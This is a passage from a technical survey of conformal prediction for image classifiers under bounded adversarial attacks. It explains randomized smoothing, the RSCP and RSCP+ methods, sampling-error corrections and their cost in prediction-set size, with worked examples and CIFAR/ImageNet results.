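# Conformal prediction under adversarial inputs: randomized smoothing and its costs

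## Background on prediction sets, bounded attacks and randomized smoothing

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers. The user picks a probability in advance, say 90%, and the set contains the true answer at least that often. For an image classifier, the answers are labels. A clear photograph might get the set {fox squirrel} and a blurred one {fox squirrel, marmot, grey fox}, so the size of the set indicates the model's uncertainty. Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders proved the basic theorem, and in 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues described the version now most widely used.

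Conformal prediction places no conditions on the model, which may be inaccurate or overconfident. It relies on one assumption about the data, which small deliberate changes to an input violate. Randomized smoothing, a technique from research on attack-resistant classifiers, averages a model's output over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how much such changes can affect the averaged output.

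### Split conformal prediction

The widely used version is split conformal prediction, which splits the labelled data into two parts. One part trains the model, and the other, the calibration set, sets a threshold. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a conformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher the better label y fits input x. The simplest choice is the probability that the classifier assigns to y.
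2. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training and compute the score of the true label for each.
3. Sort these n scores. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down and 1 − α is the target coverage.
4. For a new input x, compute the score of every possible label and keep those that reach the threshold: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≥ q}.

The standard textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), uses the opposite sign, so high scores mean bad fits. Flipping the sign reverses the inequality but does not change the sets.

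With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, α(n + 1) = 10, so q is the 10th smallest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.15 and the classifier gives a new image the probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 for four labels, the prediction set contains the first two labels.

This set contains the true label 90% of the time if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration examples. The score of its true label and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in all, and we assume for simplicity that no two are equal. Because the examples share a source, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The set misses the true label exactly when the new score is below q, which happens when at most nine calibration scores are below the new score. The new score is then among the 10 smallest of the 100. The chance of this is 10/100, so coverage is 90%.

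The same count works for any n. The probability of a miss is k/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is rounded down. Ties can only lower this probability, since a label whose score equals q is included in the set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) also gives an upper limit on coverage, which without ties exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1). With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine calibration examples, k rounds down to zero, so no threshold exists and the method can only return the trivial set of all labels.

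The whole proof depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes the test example's score from the others. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the joint distribution of the calibration and test examples stays the same under any reordering. It holds for independent draws from one distribution and for random draws without replacement from a finite pool. It is also the reason calibration uses held-out data. A network usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so a threshold computed from training scores would be too high and would reject true labels too often.

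The argument for coverage does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of labels, large enough to reach 90% coverage but otherwise useless. A better model or score gives smaller sets at the same coverage, so methods that protect conformal prediction against attack compete mostly on set size.

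### What the 90% averages over

Coverage of 90% is an average over inputs, so coverage for a particular input can be lower. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage overall. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every individual input is impossible in general without further assumptions about the data.

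The coverage figure is also an average over draws of the calibration set. Once a particular set has determined q, the long-run coverage is a fixed number that may be slightly above or below the target. Across calibration sets, this number follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. For the 99-point example this is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.90 and standard deviation about 0.03, so an unlucky draw could easily give 86% coverage. With 1,000 calibration points the coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly that many points for most purposes.

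### Two common scores

Most work on image classifiers uses one of two scores. The first is the probability score from the example above, s(x, y) = π_y(x), where π_y(x) is the output for label y of the network's final softmax layer, whose outputs are positive and sum to one. It is abbreviated as HPS or TPS. It tends to give the smallest sets on average, but it over-covers easy inputs and under-covers hard ones.

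Romano and colleagues introduced the other score in 2020 to even this out, under the name adaptive prediction sets (APS). It starts from an idealised case. If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities of the labels, one could add labels from the most likely downwards until their total passed 1 − α, and stop. Real softmax outputs are not reliable enough for that, so APS uses the running total as a score and leaves the cut-off to calibration. In the form that Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, give, with high values for good fits, the score is

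s(x, y) = −(ρ(x, y) + u · π_y(x)),

where ρ(x, y) is the total probability of all labels that the model ranks above y, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. For the image with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and with u = 0.5, the four scores are −0.30, −0.725, −0.90 and −0.975. A threshold of −0.93 admits three labels. On an image where the top label has probability 0.97 and the next 0.02, the leading scores are −0.485 and −0.98, and the same threshold admits one.

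APS scores range from −1 to 0. Adding 1 shifts them to between 0 and 1 without changing their ranking. The range matters below because the smoothing bound applies to scores with known limits.

### Attacks inside a ball

An evasion attack alters an input after the model and the threshold are already in place. The usual model of the attacker sets a budget r and allows any altered input x̃ whose Euclidean distance from the clean input x is at most r:

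B_r(x) = {x̃ : ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r}.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates these distances for images with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, 100 pixels by 25 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels. At r = 0.25, an attacker could shift 1,000 pixels by about two levels each, a change too small to notice.

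Against an ordinary classifier the attacker wants a wrong label. Against a prediction set, as Zargarbashi and colleagues define the attack, the aim is to push the true label out of the set. The calibration data stay clean. (Tampering with those is a different attack, poisoning.)

When the test input is attacked, the threshold in the 99-point proof is still the 10th smallest clean score, and the true label still drops out exactly when its score falls below that threshold. But the new score is no longer equally likely to take any of the hundred ranks, because the attacker lowers it and leaves the other 99 unchanged. Suppose the attacker's budget lets them push the new score below 30 more calibration scores. Then every example whose clean score would have ranked among the 40 smallest ends up among the 10 smallest, so the prediction sets miss 40 true labels in 100 and coverage is 60%. On real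 networks, imperceptible changes are enough to cut coverage drastically.

One fact remains available to the defender. The score that the input had before the attack is still exchangeable with the calibration scores, although the defender never observes it. Anyone who could prove a limit on how far the score moves within the ball could reason back from the altered input to the clean one. This is the route that the robust methods take, and their target is robust coverage, which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, write as

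Pr[y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ in B_r(x)] ≥ 1 − α.

Because "for every" is inside the probability, the guarantee holds even if the attacker picks the worst point in the ball with full knowledge of the network, the calibration data and the threshold. The clean input still comes from the ordinary distribution, so robust coverage is an average over inputs. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can also choose the starting photograph and always chooses a hard one.

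In an undefended network, a change to the input too small to see can lower the probability of the true label from near one to near zero, so there is no useful limit on how far an attack can move that probability.

### Gaussian smoothing

Smoothing replaces the score with one that cannot move so fast. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, compute the score, and average over the noise:

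ŝ(x, y) = E[s(x + ε, y)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The result is still a conformity score. If the defender smooths the calibration and test inputs in the same way, exchangeability holds on clean data and the rank argument still applies. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the technique in 2019 as a provable defence for classifiers, with a guarantee derived from differential privacy. Li and colleagues improved that guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible one for a classifier that takes a vote among the noisy copies. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the result from votes to averages of any bounded score, which is the form that conformal prediction requires.

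Smoothing averages the network's output over a cloud of points around x. An attacker who moves the input by r moves the centre of the cloud by r. If r is small compared with σ, the original and shifted clouds mostly overlap, so their averages cannot differ by much.

To turn this into a bound, fix a label and let h(z), a number between 0 and 1, be its unsmoothed score at input z. Let g be the average of h over the clean cloud. The attacker adds a change δ, which shifts the cloud, and we need to know how low the average of h over the shifted cloud can go. Neural networks are too complicated for us to compute this minimum directly, so the derivation uses only the value of g and searches all functions with that clean average for the one with the lowest average over the shifted cloud.

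Let μ(z) be the density of the clean cloud at z and μ′(z) that of the shifted one. The worst h must spend its high values where they count fully towards g and contribute as little as possible after the shift, that is, where the ratio μ′(z)/μ(z) is smallest. For two Gaussians with the same σ the ratio is

μ′(z)/μ(z) = exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), the position of z along the direction of the attack, and it grows in that direction. The points where the ratio is below a level t therefore form a half-space S, the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The candidate for the worst case equals 1 on S and 0 elsewhere, with the boundary placed so that S holds exactly a share g of the clean cloud.

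A short calculation, a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, confirms that nothing does worse. Take any h with values between 0 and 1 and average g, and compare its shifted average with that of the half-space:

E′[h] − P′(S) = ∫ outside S of h μ′ − ∫ inside S of (1 − h) μ′.

Outside S, μ′ is greater than tμ, and inside S it is at most tμ. Replacing μ′ by tμ in both integrals therefore cannot raise the right-hand side, which becomes t(E[h] − P(S)) = t(g − g) = 0. So the shifted average of h is at least that of the half-space.

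What remains is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ the clean cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share g of it lies on the near side of a boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(g) from the centre, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The attack moves the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which leaves a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − ‖δ‖/σ) on the near side. This is smallest when the attacker spends the whole budget, so for every x̃ within distance r of x

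ŝ(x̃, y) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − r/σ).

The mirror-image argument gives an upper limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + r/σ).

For example, suppose the true label has a smoothed score of g = 0.8 on the clean image, with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and r/σ is 0.5. Under any attack within the ball, the score stays between Φ(0.84 − 0.5), about 0.63, and Φ(0.84 + 0.5), about 0.91.

*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) states the same result in a form that recurs in the conformal literature. A smoothed score transformed by Φ⁻¹ changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

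The bound does not depend on the input's dimension or the network's architecture. This let Cohen and colleagues certify a classifier on full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defence had managed at the time. Given only g, no tighter bound is possible, because the half-space function attains this one. For real networks, which are not half-spaces, the bound can be very pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a network that returns 0.55 at every point of the cloud. Its average would stay at 0.55 under any attack, but with r/σ = 0.5 the bound allows it to fall to about 0.35.

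More noise gives a stronger bound for the same g. In the example, doubling σ to 1.0 would raise the guaranteed score from 0.63 to 0.72, and halving σ to 0.25 would lower the score to 0.44. But adding noise also changes g, because heavy noise wipes out the detail that distinguishes the classes. The smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were right on 67% of unattacked images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0.

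### Sampling the average and training on noise

The bound requires the exact average g, which nobody can compute for a neural network because it is an integral over thousands of dimensions of a function with no convenient formula. Monte Carlo estimation instead approximates g by drawing N noise vectors, running the network on the N noisy copies of the input, and averaging the N scores. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and the security of deployed models, describes smoothing certificates as built around this kind of estimator.

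A sample average differs from the true one by a random amount, so a guarantee that holds for g does not automatically hold for its estimate. A concentration inequality limits how large this difference is likely to be. Kumar and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, it guarantees that the true average is above the sample average minus √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − β, where the user chooses β. They then compute the certificate from this lower bound. The subtracted margin shrinks only with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many forward passes. In conformal prediction, the margin proved large enough to determine whether the prediction sets were useful.

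Certification takes a lot of computing time. In the original experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. On a desktop graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, this took 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. A prediction from 100 copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

The network also has to handle noisy inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and adding noise with σ = 0.5 to each of them typically moves the image a distance of about 28, more than a hundred times the attack radius of 0.25. If a network has trained only on clean photographs, its scores on such noisy images may carry little information about the label. Both guarantees would still hold, since neither the rank argument nor the half-space argument assumes a good model. But the prediction sets would be larger, because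 the smoothed scores of right and wrong labels would be too close together for the threshold to separate them. Cohen and colleagues therefore follow Lecuyer and colleagues and add Gaussian noise of the same σ to the training images. Smoothing works in principle on any network one can query, but a defender who wants small sets will usually have to train or fine-tune one with this noise.

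## The first method lowers the acceptance threshold, 2021–2022

### Earlier defences without smoothing

Before anyone combined conformal prediction with smoothing, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, tried to make prediction sets harder to fool by changing the score. Softmax outputs always sum to one, so some label can get a high score even on an image unlike anything in the training data. Hechtlinger and colleagues instead scored each label separately. They described every ImageNet image by 2,048 features from a pretrained network and estimated the density of each class's training images in that feature space. A label enters the set if its class's density at the new image reaches that class's threshold. An image far from every class gets the empty set, meaning "I don't know". At a 50% coverage target, the sets held 2.7 labels on average and a quarter of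 them were empty.

They then attacked 200 images that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly. Some of the attacks, including DeepFool and FGSM, make the smallest change that produces any wrong label. With a 75% coverage target, the true label was in 77% of the sets after DeepFool and 75% after FGSM, usually alongside the wrong label. Attacks that push the image towards one particular wrong label need larger changes, and they reduced coverage to 43% in one case and 8% in the other, mostly because the sets were empty. An empty set can serve as an alarm, but it still misses the true label, and no theorem limits how often a bounded attack can cause one. These attacks targeted the classifier's label, not the density score, so an attack on the score itself might reduce coverage further.

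Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, left the score alone and changed the threshold. Their guarantee covers any future data whose scores follow nearly the same distribution as the calibration scores. They measure the difference with an f-divergence,

D_f(P‖P₀) = ∫ f(dP/dP₀) dP₀,

where P₀ is the distribution of the calibration scores, P that of the future scores, and f a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. The user sets a limit ρ on it, and the worst distribution within the limit then has a simple effect. For f(t) = ½(t − 1)², a threshold with coverage β on the original distribution keeps coverage of at least β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) after the shift. With ρ = 0.01, a user who wants 90% should therefore calibrate for about 93.5%.

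Choosing ρ is difficult. Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for large regions of the input space where coverage is poor, and make ρ big enough to restore the target coverage there. This worked well for natural drift. On newly collected test images, standard sets covered 88% instead of 95% for CIFAR-10 and 80% instead of 90% for ImageNet, while the adjusted sets covered more without growing much. But calibration data contain no attacked images, so they cannot be used to estimate how far an attacker will move the scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues later pointed out that if the defender smooths the scores, ρ can be computed from the overlap of the clean and shifted noise distributions. For most choices of f, though, the resulting bound is looser than one derived from smoothing directly.

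### Coverage falls from 90% to about 30%

In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022), Gendler, Weng and colleagues measured how a bounded attack affects vanilla conformal prediction. They calibrated a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 for 90% coverage and got 90% on clean test images. They then let an attacker change each test image by a distance of at most 0.125, enough to shift 1,000 of its 3,072 pixel values by one brightness level out of 255. Coverage fell to about 30%.

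The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) with full access to the network. PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

The attack hurt the classifier's accuracy less than its prediction sets' coverage. The classifier still ranked the true label first on 55% of the attacked images, so on at least roughly a quarter of them, the set left out a correct top label. This can happen because the network's 93% clean accuracy was above the 90% coverage target. Calibration then sets the threshold so high that it excludes even a top-ranked label if its probability is only moderate, which leaves the set empty.

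### How RSCP works

The remedy that Gendler and colleagues proposed is randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). It takes any score between 0 and 1, smooths it with Gaussian noise as in the previous section to get ŝ, and passes the result through Φ⁻¹:

s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x, y)).

The defender computes s̃ for the true labels of the clean calibration images and takes the k-th smallest value as the threshold q̃, exactly as in vanilla conformal prediction. Only the acceptance rule for a new, possibly attacked input x̃ differs:

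C_r(x̃) = {y : s̃(x̃, y) ≥ q̃ − r/σ}.

By the half-space bound, r/σ is the furthest that an attack of radius r can push s̃ down. Gendler and colleagues cite a lemma from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which reaches the same result through the slope of the smoothed score and shows why Φ⁻¹ is the right transformation. (*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) contains an independent proof.)

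Take any direction u of unit length. The slope of the smoothed score in that direction is

u · ∇ŝ(x, y) = (1/σ) E[s(x + σZ, y)(u · Z)], with Z a standard normal vector.

Let p be the value of ŝ at x. The worst case is again a half-space function, the one with average p that equals 1 where u · Z is largest. The expectation is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the density of the standard normal, so ŝ changes by at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ per unit of distance. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) cancels, and s̃ changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever p is.

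Without the transformation, the maximum rate at which the smoothed score can change would depend on the score itself. A score near 0.5 can change at a rate of up to 0.4/σ, while one near 0 or 1 can change only slowly. Φ⁻¹ stretches both ends of the scale just enough to make the maximum rate the same everywhere, so one fixed margin works for every image and label. The same 2019 paper gives a cruder limit for the untransformed score, about 0.8/σ at every point. With r/σ = 0.5, that limit would give a margin of 0.4, so any threshold below 0.4 would become negative and the prediction set would include every label.

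### Why the true label stays in

The proof of robust coverage has three steps.

1. By the acceptance rule, the set for the attacked input contains the true label y exactly when s̃(x̃, y) ≥ q̃ − r/σ.
2. The attack can lower the score by at most r/σ, so s̃(x̃, y) ≥ s̃(x, y) − r/σ. If the clean score reached q̃, the attacked score therefore reaches q̃ − r/σ, and the true label is in the set.
3. The clean score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, so it reaches q̃ with probability at least 1 − α. Robust coverage is at least as high.

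The second step holds for every x̃ in the ball at once, as robust coverage requires. The proof still assumes that the attacker stays within r and that the clean test images are exchangeable with the calibration images.

The CIFAR experiments use a radius of r = 0.125 and a noise level of σ = 0.25, so the margin r/σ is 0.5. Suppose calibration on smoothed softmax scores yields a threshold of 0.20. On the transformed scale this is Φ⁻¹(0.20) = −0.84. Subtracting the margin gives −1.34, and Φ(−1.34) is about 0.09, which is the lowered threshold. An image with smoothed scores of 0.55, 0.22, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.04 gets two labels under the original threshold and three under the lowered one. Protecting up to r = 0.25 with the same noise would lower the threshold to about 0.03, and the prediction set would include all five labels.

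More noise reduces the margin but also blurs the images. Gendler and colleagues varied σ on CIFAR-100 with r fixed at 0.125. The prediction sets shrank as r/σ rose from 1/8 to 1/2 and grew again beyond that. At r/σ = 1/8 the noise level is 1.0, and a network used with that much noise classifies only 26% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 51% at σ = 0.25 and 71% for an ordinary network. They chose σ = 2r for all three datasets.

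### How low unprotected coverage can go

The paper's second theorem gives a lower bound on coverage under attack when a defender smooths the score but leaves the threshold at q̃ to keep the sets small. The true label is certain to stay in the set if its clean score is at least q̃ + r/σ, because an attack can lower the score by at most r/σ. The lower bound is the highest coverage level whose threshold would have been at least q̃ + r/σ.

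If the 10th smallest of 99 calibration scores is 0.20 and the margin is again 0.5, raising the threshold by the margin gives Φ(−0.84 + 0.5), or about 0.37. If the 16th smallest calibration score is the first to reach 0.37, a clean score falls below that score with probability at most 16/100, so coverage under attack is at least 84%.

The calibration data determine the floor, so the user cannot choose it in advance. The floor also applies only to smoothed scores, because the theorem requires a limit on how far the score can fall.

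### Results on three datasets

Gendler and colleagues randomly split each dataset's held-out images into equal calibration and test sets 50 times, and aimed for 90% coverage. They attacked the ordinary networks with PGD and the smoothed ones with SmoothAdv, a version of PGD that averages its gradients over noisy copies to attack the smoothed score. SmoothAdv comes from the same 2019 paper as the lemma. For the smoothed methods, they used networks trained on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. In the table below, the RSCP rows come from a rerun by Yan and colleagues at the same radii and noise levels, but the number of noisy copies comes from the original experiments. HPS is the plain softmax score and APS is the cumulative one.

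| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Network | ResNet-110 | ResNet-110 | ResNet-50 |
| Attack radius r | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Noisy copies N | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Coverage, vanilla (HPS) | 27.3% | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| Coverage, smoothed score with original threshold (HPS) | 86.8% | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| Coverage, RSCP (HPS) | 93.5% | 93.4% | 94.1% |
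| Average set size, RSCP (HPS) | 2.1 | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| Coverage, RSCP (APS) | 95.7% | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| Average set size, RSCP (APS) | 2.8 | 16.2 | 51.7 |

Smoothing and noise training account for most of the recovery, together raising coverage on CIFAR-10 from 27% to 87%. Lowering the threshold recovers the rest and provides the guarantee. The measured coverage of the smoothed score was slightly above the lower bound from the second theorem. A better attack might reduce coverage to that bound, so 87% may be optimistic.

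Under attack, RSCP's coverage exceeds its 90% target by three to six percentage points. The margin allows for a drop of r/σ in every true label's score, and the attack evidently lowered most scores by less. The defender always lowers the threshold, so the prediction sets contain extra labels whether or not anyone attacks. On clean images RSCP also covered more than 90%, with sets about as large as under attack. Gendler and colleagues suggest running an attack detector first and using RSCP only on inputs that it flags. That would give smaller sets on ordinary images, but the guarantee would depend on the detector, which an attacker can also try to fool.

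APS sets are larger than HPS sets, especially on ImageNet, but their coverage is more even across classes. On CIFAR-10, APS coverage was close to the target in every class, while HPS sets tended to miss the true label too often in four of the ten classes.

RSCP needed noise training to return small prediction sets. With a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images and σ = 0.5, it kept its coverage but returned nine of the ten labels on average. The architecture mattered less. DenseNet and ResNet gave similar results, while VGG gave larger sets, particularly on CIFAR-100.

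On the same CIFAR-10 attacks, the method of Cauchois and colleagues fell short of 90% coverage with an ordinary network and with networks trained on light noise (σ = 0.0625 and 0.125). It reached the target only with the network trained at σ = 0.25, where its sets were larger than RSCP's for HPS and the same size for APS. Even then, coverage was not guaranteed, because the method estimated ρ from clean data.

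The running time depends mainly on the N forward passes. The number of labels hardly matters, because each pass yields the scores for all labels. On a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a CIFAR-10 prediction set took 0.019 seconds without smoothing and 4.9 seconds with 256 noisy copies run one after another. Running all the copies as one batch cut this to 0.031 seconds. An ImageNet set took 0.10 seconds without smoothing and 0.44 seconds with a batch of 64. Graphics memory limited the batch to that size.

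### Random changes instead of chosen ones

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, reran RSCP with the published code and also found it too conservative. With noise-trained networks under attack, its coverage exceeded 95% on all three datasets. With ordinary networks and random changes instead of attacks, its APS sets averaged 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet.

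aPRCP offers a weaker guarantee, which covers a random change within the ball instead of the worst one. It splits the 90% target into two parts. For each calibration image, it perturbs the input many times and finds the score that, for example, 94.7% of the perturbed copies reach. It then sets the threshold so that 95% of these scores are at or above it. The score of a new image with a random change reaches the threshold with a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.947, or 90%. The method needs neither smoothing nor extra forward passes at test time, and it cut the sets by about 20 labels on average on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

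An attacker does not pick changes at random, however, and can search for the harmful ones even if 94.7% of the ball is harmless. A variant of aPRCP stayed within two points of the target against the attacks that Ghosh and colleagues tried, and its sets were more than ten labels smaller than those of RSCP on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The theorem does not extend this result to other attacks.

### The missing sampling bound

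RSCP's own guarantee also has a gap, which Gendler and colleagues acknowledged. The theorem applies to the exact average ŝ, but the algorithm uses the mean over N noisy copies instead. This seemed harmless in their experiments, where raising N above 256, or even above 64, barely changed coverage or set size. They left bounding the sampling error, and building that bound into the method, to future work.

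Without that bound, the second step of the proof fails. The true average cannot fall by more than r/σ on the transformed scale, but an estimate of it can, because the noise draws for the attacked image may be unrepresentative. With 256 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error margin of about 0.12 in either direction, which is larger than the lowered threshold of 0.09 in the example above. With the 64 copies used for ImageNet, the margin is 0.23. Yan and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the original, later judged the guarantee invalid in practice for this reason and set out to repair it.

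## The missing sampling correction and what it did to set size, 2023–2024

### Why bounding every score is costly

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski describe RSCP's original guarantee as only asymptotically valid, since it holds only in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies. The obvious repair is to put a Hoeffding margin around every average used in the proof. This is easy for the test image but harder for the threshold, which is a quantile of all the calibration scores, so a proof about its exact value seems to require every calibration margin to hold at once. Yan and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 calibration images, if each margin holds with probability 0.999, all of them hold together with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005.

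The correction is less harmful than that number suggests, because the Hoeffding margin depends on the failure probability β only through a logarithm. A defender can therefore require much more confidence for each image with only a moderate increase in the margin. Suppose we divide a total failure probability of 0.002 equally among the 10,000 images. Each image then gets β = 0.0000002, and with N = 256 the margin is 0.174, compared with 0.116 at β = 0.001. Zargarbashi and colleagues later divided the error budget this way. Yan and colleagues expected such a correction to hurt performance and looked for a proof that needs fewer margins.

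### RSCP+ uses the sampled average as the score

RSCP+ calibrates directly on ŝ_N(x, y), the average score of label y over N noisy copies of x, instead of treating it as an estimate. This average is random, but conformal prediction allows random scores (APS already contains a random tie-breaker) as long as every image gets its randomness in the same way. Calibrating on ŝ_N is therefore valid for clean images at any N, even N = 1. The threshold q is a quantile of the ŝ_N scores themselves, so it has no sampling error to correct.

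The proof must still bound how far an attack can lower ŝ_N for one test image. Let b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). The proof relates the clean sampled score to the attacked one through the exact averages ŝ.

1. Calibrate at 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α. The true label's clean score then satisfies ŝ_N(x, y) ≥ q with at least that probability.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the exact clean average is at least ŝ_N(x, y) − b, except with probability β.
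3. By the half-space bound, the exact attacked average is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x, y)) − r/σ). This step cannot fail.
4. By Hoeffding's inequality again, the attacked sampled score is at least the exact attacked average minus b, except with probability β.

Together the steps give the acceptance rule

C⁺(x̃) = {y : ŝ_N(x̃, y) + b ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q − b) − r/σ)}.

The failure probabilities are α − 2β, β and β, which add up to α, so coverage is at least 1 − α. The proof needs two margins regardless of the size of the calibration set. The defender never sees the clean image in step 2, but the inequality still holds for it.

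Step 4 requires the defender to draw the noise after the attacker has chosen x̃. If the attacker could predict the noise, for example because the software always uses the same random seed, they could search for an image whose particular noisy copies score badly, and the theorem would not apply.

### What the margin costs

With β = 0.001, calibrating at 90.2% instead of 90% makes almost no difference. The margin b, which is 0.116 for N = 256, matters much more because it enters the rule twice, once on each side.

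Consider a label that scores zero on every noisy copy. With r/σ = 0.5, it enters the set if

0.116 ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q − 0.116) − 0.5).

Since Φ⁻¹(0.116) is about −1.195, this holds whenever Φ⁻¹(q − 0.116) is at most −0.695, which means q − 0.116 is at most 0.244. So if the threshold q is about 0.36 or lower, RSCP+ accepts every label for every image. In the earlier example with q = 0.20, RSCP returned three of the five labels, and RSCP+ would return all five. Much of this increase comes from the sampling margins, since even with r = 0, any threshold up to 0.23 would give the trivial set. Accepting more risk by setting β = 0.01 lowers the cut-off only from 0.36 to 0.30, and the defender has to calibrate at 92%.

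Thresholds for 90% coverage tend to be low because the hardest tenth of the calibration images sets them, and the network gives the true label little probability on those images. Yan and colleagues ran RSCP+ with the ordinary scores, HPS and APS, using the same networks and radii as the earlier experiments. With both scores, it returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, so the sets were uninformative even though the guarantee was now correct.

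### Reshaping the score

Lowering a threshold by a fixed amount lets in every label whose score lies just below it, so it adds few labels if few scores lie there. Yan and colleagues therefore change the score so that fewer values fall near the threshold. They reshape the base score before smoothing, since the 1/σ limit holds for any base score between 0 and 1. Stretching the smoothed score itself would break that limit. A reshaping that preserves the order of the scores also leaves the vanilla prediction sets unchanged.

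Their post-training transformation has two steps. It needs a further held-out set of 500 labelled images, separate from the calibration set.

The first step replaces a score with its rank. Let u be the share of the 500 held-out true-label scores that lie below it. For true labels of new images, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The second step applies a steep sigmoid centred on α:

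v = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − α)/T)), with α = 0.1 and T = 1/400.

The transformation maps a score at the 10% point of the held-out scores to 0.5, one at the 9% point to 0.02 and one at the 11% point to 0.98, so nearly all scores end up close to 0 or 1. The smoothed score is then roughly the share of noisy copies on which the label scores higher than a tenth of the held-out true labels. For example, a true label whose softmax probability stays at 0.2 under noise has a smoothed score of 0.2 before the transformation and close to 1 after it, provided 0.2 is well above the 10% point. This can raise the threshold from below the sampling margin to above it.

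The transformation also helps RSCP without the sampling correction. On CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold by r/σ added 0.63 labels to the average set with the plain softmax score and 0.31 with the transformed one. Yan and colleagues prove that, for a one-dimensional problem with two classes, the transformation's limiting case, a score that jumps from 0 to 1, leaves the fewest scores near the threshold of any increasing score.

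Yan and colleagues construct another one-dimensional case, in which the transformation can increase set size. Outside the range of the data, the base score favours the wrong class by a negligible amount. The sigmoid turns this difference into near certainty, and strong noise moves many noisy copies into that region. At σ = 0.3 the average set grew from 0.525 to 0.529 labels, while at σ = 0.1 and 0.2 the transformation still reduced set size. Because the increase is small and the example needs a specially built score, they consider it unlikely in practice.

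### Training for small robust sets

The other remedy changes the network. Stutz and colleagues had proposed conformal training in 2021, which imitates calibration and prediction inside each training batch. One part of the batch sets a threshold and the other part receives prediction sets. Sorting and thresholding have no useful gradients, so the method uses smooth versions of both, in which each label has a degree of membership c(y) between 0 and 1. The loss is

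(1 − c(true label)) + λ · max(0, Σ c(y) − κ),

where the sum runs over all labels. It penalises missing the true label and, with κ = 1, any set larger than one label.

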